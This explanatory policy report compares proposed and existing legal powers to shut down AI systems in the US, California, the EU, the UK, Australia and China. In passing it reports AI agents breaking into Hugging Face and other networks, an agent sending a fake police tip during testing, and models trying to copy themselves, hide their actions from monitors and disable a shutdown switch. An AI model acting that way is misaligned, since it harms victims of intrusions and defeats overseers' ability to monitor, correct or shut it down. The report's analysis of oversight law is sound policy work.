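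Violating the emergency provisions could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in more than $20 million a day, so it could refuse to comply for a while and still come out ahead. The department also has to give notice and offer a hearing before it can impose a fine. In an emergency, the Attorney General's power to go to court is more useful, because a judge can order compliance at once. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that the bill would make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, but the text has no such rule, and its fines apply only to breaches of the bill's own duties.

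### A company's switch, a judge's order and a state's plan

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to install a way for people to shut it down. He wants developers to control the shutdown mechanism. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, according to FOX 13 Seattle. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the subject instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. The Senate has therefore never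 voted on the bill itself.

Anthropic backs a bill that would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a system. The bill's thresholds are 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which is close to the definition of a catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and far above the AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds of ten deaths or $100 million.

California published recommendations on 18 November that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and have developers' containment protocols verified. It could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The recommendations are not yet a bill. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from a website on managing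 AI risk, reports that the governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January.

A day later, three members of the US House, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It includes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger and would let states adopt stronger rules.

The table compares the two kill-switch bills with California's plan. A dash means that news reports and summaries of the proposal do not give that detail.

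| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred: 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown, concealment, or loss of control | An emergency, as the developer sees it | "An emergency" |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | The developer | The state |
| What is switched off | An account, all user access, or the whole model | The developer's model | — |
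| Deadline | None in hours; the company must confirm "as soon as practicable" | No government order to obey | "Immediate" |
| Court review | Afterwards, in the D.C. Circuit | No government order to review | — |
| Expiry | None | The developer decides when to restart | — |
| Testing | No drills; an audit after an order | — | Independent testing; verified containment protocols |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | — | — |
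| Status | In the House, no vote; lapses on 3 January | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September; lapses on 3 January | Not yet a bill |

Two further measures deal with AI agents without creating a power to shut them down. The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give NIST, the federal standards agency, a year to write standards for organisations that use agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent. They would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to comply. The bill is modest, but it addresses a problem that the kill-switch bills do not, because an operator can revoke an agent's credentials only if it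 knows which agents it has and what they can reach.

The other measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help a company notice trouble sooner. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so no official can use it to order a shutdown.

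Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. This criticism is fair to the proposals as a group, but less fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which names one person to decide and lists what that person can order. The bill's main weakness is in how it handles when a shutdown would be justified.

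### What counts as an incident?

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an incident can be covered even if it hurts no one. An incident qualifies if a system hides one of its actions or capabilities from a monitoring mechanism, or if something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. A "loss-of-control scenario", defined in the bill as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, also qualifies. Examples include an agent that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting and one that obtains its own weights.

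Like the definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, this one is flawed because everyday failures can meet it. In October Anthropic reported that one of its agents had sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during internal testing. If an agent did this while working for a customer, it would arguably be pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and the Secretary could declare a covered incident. Large developers run so many agents that each probably has a similar incident every week. In practice, the main limit on the Secretary would be the requirement that orders be proportionate.

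The bill is also too narrow in that it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where nearly all of the summer's incidents occurred. The sponsors define red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when OpenAI's agents left their environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the test was still running. The power might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which its supporters cite to justify it.

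The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests in order to find it, and a rule that punished them for finding it would discourage testing. The drafters could keep that protection and still cover real break-ins by ending the exclusion whenever a system gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers.

The federal bill's reporting deadline is also poorly matched to its emergency power. A company would have 15 days to tell the department about a covered incident, with no shorter deadline for urgent cases like the 24 hours in California's SB 53. A developer could legally know for two weeks that an agent was operating out of control without telling the only official able to order a shutdown.

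### Orders that reach the wrong company

The bill would give the government power mainly over developers, the firms most likely to stop a runaway agent without being told. It would also cover deployers that build a covered model into their own service and earn enough from it, but generally not hosts. An order could suspend accounts or shut down a model, but it could not make a data centre switch off a tenant's servers or a network firm disconnect them.

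Colgan and colleagues likewise find that current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. In their example, a mid-sized firm runs an agent on leased servers. The firm probably earns far less than $500 million from the agent, so the bill does not apply to it. The bill does apply to the developer of the underlying model, but the developer controls neither the agent nor the hardware. The data centre could stop the agent within minutes, but the bill gives nobody the power to order it to do so.

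The Secretary may revise the definitions by rule every year, taking account of how a developer makes its model weights available. A future rule could therefore cover smaller firms, but it could do little about models with published weights, because their users may be anonymous or abroad. Marlin, a security practitioner quoted by Computer Weekly, says the bill "controls providers, not crime" because criminals can run "open or foreign copies no US order can reach".

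Lieu's case for the bill is consistent with this limit. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) bases the urgency on closed-weight models that were already breaking into other companies. Developers can switch these models off, and the power would be useful if one refused, hesitated or disputed the facts. No developer did so in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were slow to notice what their models were doing, but there is no sign that any of them wanted the intrusions to continue.

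### Hospitals at 2 a.m. on a Sunday

Suppose an AI agent is spreading through hospital networks at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Staff at several hospitals have lost access to patient records, and the intruder's speed suggests it is an AI system. No one at the hospitals knows that the agent is running on a large American developer's servers through an ordinary customer account.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, someone must first connect the attack with the developer. The hospitals can call CISA or the FBI, but their records contain stolen passwords and strange commands, not the name of a model. CISA would probably have to ask each large developer to search its logs. A developer that finds the account can suspend it immediately without an order. A quick response therefore depends on having the right phone numbers and on night staff with authority to act, neither of which the bill requires.

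If the developer hesitates, the Secretary can act only if this is a covered incident. By 2 a.m. fewer than ten people have died and nobody has added up the damage, so the Secretary would have to rely on loss of control, which depends on what the customer told the agent to do. If the customer asked for a security check of one clinic and the agent went much further, the incident meets the definition. If the customer is a criminal who ordered the attack, the operator intended the goal but the developer did not, and the bill's phrase "developer or operator" leaves it unclear whether that meets the definition. Officials cannot know at that hour which kind of customer this is. Evidence that the agent had hidden its actions from the developer's monitoring would settle the matter, but only the developer is likely to have it.

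The Secretary must also consult two other senior officials, with no exception for urgent cases and no mention of deputies. A phone call would be enough, and an administration that had prepared could finish the paperwork within an hour. An order to suspend one account would be easy to justify, but stopping the whole model would be harder to justify because other hospitals might be using it that night to read scans or check prescriptions.

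The AI Emergency Button Act would work faster if the developer were willing. The developer's duty manager could press the button without consulting the federal government or proving that the event met a definition. But if the manager wanted to wait for the company's lawyers, the bill would give no official the power to overrule that decision. The government would have to rely on existing laws, and would most likely ask a judge for a restraining order.

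Under the bill that Anthropic backs, the matter would go before a judge in any case. Courts have judges on call for emergencies, so a Sunday morning hearing is realistic, but the Commerce Department would have to assemble its evidence first. Much would depend on whether it could count expected deaths. If it had to wait for 50 actual casualties, the order would come far too late for the hospitals. A judge who could act on expected harm might decide that a few disabled intensive-care units were enough.

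Under all three approaches, there is nobody to give an order to if the agent runs on published weights on rented servers. Marlin told Computer Weekly that an agent may already have found flaws, built tools to exploit them and gained a foothold in the systems it attacked. A switch would therefore have to cut off "what the agent can do and touch" as well as the model. Even after a successful order, the hospitals would still have to find every stolen password and hidden account before they could safely reconnect.

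### Could an administration abuse the power?

Others share Kennedy's distrust of a government-controlled kill switch. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, predicts that the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop intrusions.

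The worry is reasonable whoever is in office. Because minor failures can count as covered incidents, a Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could usually find one to cite. The administration had already intervened against a particular developer's products in June, when it suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. An order to slow or suspend a model for a few weeks could drive customers to a competitor permanently, even if a court later overturned the order.

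The bill includes some safeguards. An order must be proportionate, the Secretary must report to Congress, and the company can challenge the order in court. But the report has no deadline, and the bill does not say whether judges should examine the evidence themselves or largely defer to the Secretary. An order stays in force until the Secretary lifts it or a court sets it aside, and nobody has to show that the danger continues.

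The Cato Institute's advice on governors' emergency powers would fix much of this. The institute says a declaration should rest on objective, verifiable findings, for example by a technical body independent of the company involved, and that public anxiety or a laboratory's internal warning should not be enough. It also recommends that declarations lapse unless the legislature approves them within a short period, such as 14 days, and that each renewal require a new vote and new evidence. The institute points out that Michigan and Pennsylvania limited emergency powers during the pandemic only after their governors had used them, which made the reforms needlessly partisan.

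It argues that its reforms would not prevent a governor from acting in the first hours. That is true of the time limits, but requiring an independent finding before an order could easily delay it by days. In July, OpenAI took until the 20th to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had all the logs. It would be better to let the Secretary act on reasonable evidence and have the order lapse after a few days unless an independent body had confirmed the facts. A judge could handle renewals more quickly than Congress, which might be out of session.

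### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

The Senate had a similar argument in 2010 about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That June, Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the President declare a national cyber emergency and impose emergency measures on the operators of critical networks. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would expire after 30 days unless the President renewed them. A Senate committee approved the bill the same month and added a limit of 120 days without Congress's consent.

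Its opponents called it an "internet kill switch", and the name stuck. Civil-liberties groups feared that a president could use vague language about emergencies to cut off communications and silence critics. An earlier bill by Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe had added to the suspicion, because its first version let the President order the "limitation or shutdown" of internet traffic to compromised networks. Lieberman strengthened these fears by saying in a television interview that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability.

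The sponsors argued, with good reason, that section 706 of the Communications Act already gave the President a broader and cruder power, which their bill would replace with a more limited one, but they persuaded few people. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests, and the sponsors struggled to dispel the comparison. The senators reintroduced their bill the next month as the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, with a sentence stating that no official could shut down the internet. Neither version reached a Senate floor vote. A successor in 2012 dropped the emergency powers but still failed, largely because business groups and most Republicans opposed its security standards for private companies.

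Fear of abuse was only part of why Congress passed nothing, but it delayed the sponsors by two years and led them to give up the emergency power. Their bill was more careful than the AI Kill Switch Act because it had a time limit and a duty to choose the least disruptive measure. But the 2026 bill has a far smaller target. Suspending one company's model does not stop citizens from communicating, so the comparison with Egypt is weaker. Lieu and Moran also put "kill switch" in their bill's title, a label the earlier sponsors spent months denying, which suggests that they expect the public to like it.

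### False alarms and sudden outages

Rand Paul objected in the Senate on grounds of scope, asking, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" Most would not have to under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the makers of such tools rarely earn $500 million a year from them. But many tools depend on a large developer's model and would stop working, or work worse, if that model went offline.

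The bill only partly addresses this. When writing its rules, the department must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require a backup or an earlier version for services that depend on the model. The Secretary has no such duty when issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which is different from weighing the incident against the damage a shutdown would do. Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a response includes that comparison, and the drafters could add it to the bill in one sentence.

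Outages in November showed how a false alarm might start. They hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within a short time (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that officials had investigated and found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another state. An official with a new shutdown power would have faced these failures before the investigation was finished, while rogue agents were already in the news. If the official had wrongly blamed a widely used model and shut it down, the government would have caused another outage.

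The switch could also attract attackers. Marlin calls a shutdown button at every large AI company "a prize" for anyone who wants to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. A thief could not disable every model at once, because the government would hold no central button. A forged order is a more realistic danger. An employee who receives an urgent message at night that appears to come from Homeland Security would have to decide within minutes whether it is real, and the bill includes no procedure for verifying orders. Agreed contacts and a call-back procedure would help and would cost very little.

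### A switch that nobody has tried

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have a shutdown mechanism but would not require them to test it. CISA's standards for shutting down a system would be voluntary, and officials would audit a company only after it had confirmed that it carried out an order. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a developer's switch failed during an emergency because of a software fault, the developer could repair it three weeks later and face no penalty. This exemption makes sense for late paperwork but should not apply to emergency orders.

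The department would also have 90 days after enactment to write the rule requiring companies to maintain the mechanism. CISA seems unlikely to meet that deadline, given how long its incident-reporting rule has taken. The Secretary's power to give orders does not depend on the rule, so for some time the department might be able to order a shutdown that a company had never prepared for.

An untested shutdown mechanism is riskier for AI than for most machines. Semafor notes that models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch, although attempting these things is far from succeeding at them. Ordinary faults are at least as likely to cause problems. For example, a company may not know how many copies of a model are running, or which customers will lose a service they need. Bureau of AI recommends that companies record who can disable each important system, how long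 it takes and what stops working as a result. They should rehearse a shutdown on paper and then, where feasible, hold a live drill. California's plan for verified containment protocols is closer to this approach than any of the federal bills.

Thierer objects that companies will meet mandatory standards and then stop, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety". That can happen, especially if a rule requires only that a mechanism exist. The objection is weaker against drills, because they would show the company and the regulator how well the mechanism works. Reason also describes fears that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the sponsors must have started work before the disclosure, even if the incident drew attention to the bill.

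Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, doubts that a kill switch is the right priority. He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and he would rather make monitoring compulsory. Microsoft's current chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed kill switches that people control. The summer's evidence favours Gates on what to do first. OpenAI already had the means to stop its agents in July, so a law that required only a switch would not have shortened the attack.

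Supporters of the bills make a stronger case about what happens after someone raises the alarm. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors stress both the technical ability to stop a system and the authority to order it. If officials already know who decides, and the company has learned from a drill how to comply, they don't have to work this out in the first hours of an emergency. In the hospital example, this could save most of a night. Any general estimate of the time saved is a guess, because no government has yet given such an order.

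### What could pass in 2027

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, hopes the new Congress will take up the AI Kill Switch Act. He told Giella that 81 per cent of voters in the group's pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety, though an advocacy group's poll is weak evidence of support for any particular bill. The main bills have sponsors from both parties. They will need votes from both, because Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Axios also reported that in September his officials were urging other G20 countries to regulate AI lightly.

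A broader bill may have a better chance of passing than a separate kill switch. An updated version of the FRONTIER Act would create a federal Office of AI Security, require more incident reports and guarantee independent verifiers access inside AI companies. According to Bureau of AI, it would also introduce civil penalties for near misses. The verifiers' access would help officials judge whether a shutdown was justified. The penalties could make that harder, because a company that expects to be fined for near misses has a reason not to look for them.

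California could act before Congress does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, so a state order would reach the most important companies without any federal law. If Congress then passed a similar power, a developer might receive two orders about the same incident, one to slow a model and one to shut it down. Neither the SAFE AI Act's allowance for stronger state rules nor California's recommendations settle which order the company should follow in the first hour.

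## What can other governments order?

The US government can give orders to the companies behind most of the leading models. Other governments mainly have to act on what is within their own borders, such as data centres, networks and customers. Of the four jurisdictions compared here, only the European Union has a main power that applies to developers. The UK and Australia rely on powers over infrastructure, and China has long had sweeping emergency powers over places and networks.

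| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it reaches | How fast | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Normally at least 10 working days to hear the provider; less if urgent | EU courts |
| EU, NIS2 instructions | An incident to prevent or remedy | National authorities | The most important operators, including many cloud and data-centre firms | At once if waiting would impede the response | National courts |
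| UK, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | A threat of serious damage that existing law may not handle in time | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Almost anything in the UK | Hours | Parliament, within 7 days of receiving the regulations; courts |
| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A compromised system, or the threat of one, that endangers national security | Secretary of State | Regulated operators, IT firms and designated suppliers | Untried | Parliament, unless publication would harm national security |
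| Australia, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | A serious incident affecting critical infrastructure that no other law can deal with | Home Affairs Minister; two more ministers for an intervention | Operators and some of their suppliers | Consultation first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose | Courts, on limited grounds |
| China, Emergency Response Law and Cybersecurity Law | An emergency; for network restrictions, a major public-security incident | Local or central government; the State Council for networks | Equipment, premises, power and communications in an area | At once | A report to the local legislature's standing committee |

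Colgan and colleagues describe an agent running on leased servers, out of its developer's reach. Their example is a useful test of what other governments could order if the servers were in Frankfurt, Slough, Sydney or Shanghai instead of the United States.

### The European Union: taking a product off the market

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models that companies use to build many different products. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, so the request works much like an order.

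The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new customers, while a recall can include "disabling the use" of a system that customers already have. If the same definitions apply to models, a recall could require a developer to stop serving a model to its European customers.

The Commission has to gather evidence first. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning of a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat this condition for a withdrawal, but judges would expect at least as much evidence for the harsher measure.

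The Commission may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. The provider has a right to be heard, normally over at least ten working days. In an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. A provider that goes to court must comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend the decision.

European regulators use the same method against unsafe toys and machinery. It works well when a developer refuses to fix a dangerous flaw in a model, and it reaches American developers because the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market. It is poorly suited to stopping a runaway agent. If an agent on servers in Virginia were breaking into hospitals in Lyon, its developer could comply by cutting off European customers while the agent carried on. As in the Medicare case, the Act also largely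 exempts unreleased models. In the Frankfurt example, the Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but the developer does not control the leased servers.

Member states hold the power over the servers and also keep sole responsibility for national security. Under NIS2, national authorities can give the most important operators binding instructions on how to prevent or remedy an incident. Applying this to the Frankfurt data centre raises two difficulties. First, the directive covers the security of an operator's own services, and an operator whose tenant attacks other people may have suffered no incident itself. Second, a data-centre firm answers to the country of its main establishment. If the Frankfurt operator had its European headquarters in Dublin, the German authorities would have to ask the Irish authorities for help.

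Ordinary police law may be quicker. In Hesse, the German state that includes Frankfurt, the authorities can take whatever measures are necessary to avert a specific danger to public safety. They can act against whoever controls the thing causing the danger, regardless of fault. This avoids the American argument over malice and intent. The police would still need evidence that the attacks came from those servers. Other member states have different laws.

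### The United Kingdom's emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make temporary law in an emergency. An emergency includes any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through disruption to health services, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The event may take place abroad. An AI agent disabling hospitals would qualify, regardless of who built it or why it was doing so.

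The need for the regulations must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or possibly too weak. The government can also act if checking whether existing law is adequate would risk serious delay. This is a practical advantage over the American position, because ministers do not have to wait while lawyers work through half a dozen statutes.

The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for him would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including allowing property to be confiscated or destroyed. A minister could therefore have someone take over the leased servers in Slough and switch them off, probably within hours if officials had draft regulations ready.

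Most of the safeguards apply after the regulations are made. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they last no more than 30 days, although the government can make new ones. Each measure must be proportionate, and courts can strike the regulations down for breaching human rights. Anyone who disobeys the regulations faces at most three months in prison. Like the American states' time limits, the 30-day limit could be too short to neutralise the threat.

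The Act's main weakness is that nobody has used it in anything like an AI emergency. Ministers did not use it even during the COVID-19 pandemic, relying instead on public-health law and a new statute. Officials facing an AI emergency might be similarly reluctant to use it, or might lose hours drafting regulations from scratch.

The UK also has a narrower power over networks. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets the Secretary of State direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a network or service to protect public safety or national security. The provider can object afterwards. American law allows the President to close cable networks only when there is a threat of war, so the British condition is much easier to meet. Such an order could cut off the Slough data centre from outside, if officials knew every firm connecting it.

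### Directions under the new cyber bill

The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add a power to direct individual firms. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026. As of 30 November, the government still planned to pass the bill.

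According to a UK Government policy paper, the Secretary of State can issue a direction only if they consider that a compromised system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. Directions can be given to operators of essential services, certain IT and digital service providers, and suppliers that a regulator has designated as critical. A minister told the Lords, in a debate published by Westminster Brief, that large data centres would count as essential services, so the operator in Slough could probably be given a direction.

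It is less certain whether the minister could order the operator to switch off a tenant. As under NIS2, the difficulty is that the data centre's own systems may be working perfectly. The minister could point to the systems the agent has compromised elsewhere, but the operator might reply that another organisation's breach does not justify an order against it. It is also somewhat unclear what a direction can require. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), a record of the committee debate, shows that the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick proposed adding "a requirement to remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities". He evidently thought the clause should mention this expressly.

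Ministers must put each direction before Parliament unless that would be "contrary to the interests of national security", according to a speaker in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53*. The speaker asked what part Parliament's intelligence committee would have in checking the power. If the committee had none, a secret direction to a data centre might receive no outside scrutiny unless the operator went to court.

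UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* covers AI developers less clearly than data centres. In August, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates. Its stated purpose was to probe what the definition included. A developer could still come under the bill as a critical supplier, for example if an energy company depended on its model, but this would help in an emergency only if a regulator had already designated the developer.

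### Why the British government rejected a kill switch

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to go further than the bill. It would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them. The text appears in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Computer Weekly describes the intended trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have received notice and could have challenged an order in the High Court.

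The bill left the Commons in June without this power. Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried again in early September with his own amendment, arguing that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown".

The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for developing their products safely and the bill would strengthen the defences of essential services and data centres. Officials did not rule out further targeted measures if they were proportionate.

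The argument about other countries is correct for a model that runs abroad. The critic quoted in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, makes a similar point about systems built in the United States. But Sobel's amendment was aimed at data centres in Britain, where an order could work. The government's answer does not address agents running there, and a kill switch could be worth having even if it could not stop every dangerous system.

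A better objection would have been that ministers already have the Civil Contingencies Act. Clement-Jones is right that no statute clearly provides for an AI shutdown, but the Act is broad enough to allow one. The case for a new power is therefore that it could be faster and more precise. A specific law could name the official who decides, require data centres to keep a contact on duty, and limit the order to one tenant's servers. Sobel's wording did little of this and left the details to later regulations. It also put whole data centres first among its targets, although closing one could cut off hospitals and banks uninvolved in the emergency.

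In October the government moved some way towards its critics' position. On the 12th it said it would explore strengthening the bill, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), a law firm's digest. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how such incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation to follow.

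Commentators disagree about how far the new clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She worries about the consequences, because Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Miller, who works for an AI security company, thinks the clause does too little. In *Cyber security*, he describes it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of such an incident, he said he might have to write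 to her with one.

Neither describes a power to stop anything. The clause may help officials understand an incident afterwards, but its trigger depends on the incident's cause, which is often unknown at first. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have been enabled by AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding, and nobody had disclosed who was responsible. At that stage, officials could not have shown that anyone had lost control of an agent.

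Gruetzemacher lists a 2026 study of gaps in the British government's preparations for loss of control, by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee on national resilience said the government appeared "complacent" about cyber threats and urged it to regulate more widely. The committee was mainly concerned with Russia, China and Iran, but its complaint that regulators need more staff and money applies equally to AI. Burnham has since announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It would be an obvious place to decide in advance which of these powers ministers would use.

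### Australia: the state at the keyboard

Australia has the most detailed powers of the four for dealing with a cyberattack in progress. Parliament added them in 2021 as Part 3A of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, and extended them to other kinds of serious incident in 2024.

The Home Affairs Minister must be satisfied that an incident is affecting a critical infrastructure asset, such as a major hospital or a power station, or is likely to. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no other regulatory system that offers a practical and effective response. The minister can then authorise the head of the Home Affairs department to use three kinds of power:

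- An **information direction** requires a company to hand over what it knows about the incident.
- An **action direction** requires a company to do something or stop doing it. The company must be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and the measure must be proportionate and technically feasible.
- An **intervention request** sends in the Australian Signals Directorate, whose staff can analyse and change software, delete data and disconnect computers. The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must both agree, and an action direction must be unlikely to work.

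The design resembles Gruetzemacher's step-by-step escalation. It also solves a problem that the British bill and NIS2 leave open, because when an incident affects one critical asset, the minister can authorise directions about other assets in any critical sector, including data storage and processing. An attack on a hospital in Melbourne could therefore justify an order to the Sydney data centre where the agent was running, even if the data centre's own systems were sound.

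The minister must consult the company before authorising an action direction or an intervention, unless the delay would defeat its purpose. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. Someone who disobeys an action direction can go to prison for up to two years. Companies cannot use the usual statutory route for challenging government decisions, but they can still ask the higher courts to rule on whether the minister acted lawfully.

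These powers barely apply to foreign developers. The Act applies outside Australia, but it protects only assets inside the country, and its directions go to the owners and operators of those assets and the firms that manage part of them. If a hospital had handed some of its operations to an American company's agent, the government could argue that the company was managing part of the hospital. A developer whose agent broke in has no such connection. An information direction to OpenAI would have been the useful one in the Medicare breach, but the Act provides no clear basis for it.

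The limit would matter less if the developer wanted to help, as OpenAI says it does. It matters most when an agent attacks Australia from servers in a third country. The Australian government could then order its own companies to disconnect or block traffic, but it could not have the agent switched off. The regulator planned for 2027 might partly address this through duties for developers that do business in Australia.

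### China: wide powers, thin preparation

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides the handling of an emergency into four phases. Officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for warning signs, respond when one happens and rebuild afterwards. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 added AI to this system. Zhang and colleagues note that the plan lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". They take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI.

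In an emergency caused by an accident or natural disaster, the law lets governments restrict the use of equipment and close premises. After a public-security incident, they can also control the supply of electricity to an area. A local government in Shanghai could therefore cut the data centre's power or order it to shut down. Unlike the US Secretary of Energy, it would not have to show that the electricity supply was at risk. Officials would have to classify the AI incident as one of the law's types of emergency, but the Cybersecurity Law already refers major cyber incidents to the emergency system.

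The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in particular regions to protect national security and public order during a major public-security incident. The State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve them. Chinese authorities imposed such restrictions long before the law existed, cutting most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after deadly riots there in July 2009. The shutdown harmed the region's residents, and no American or European government has tried containment on that scale.

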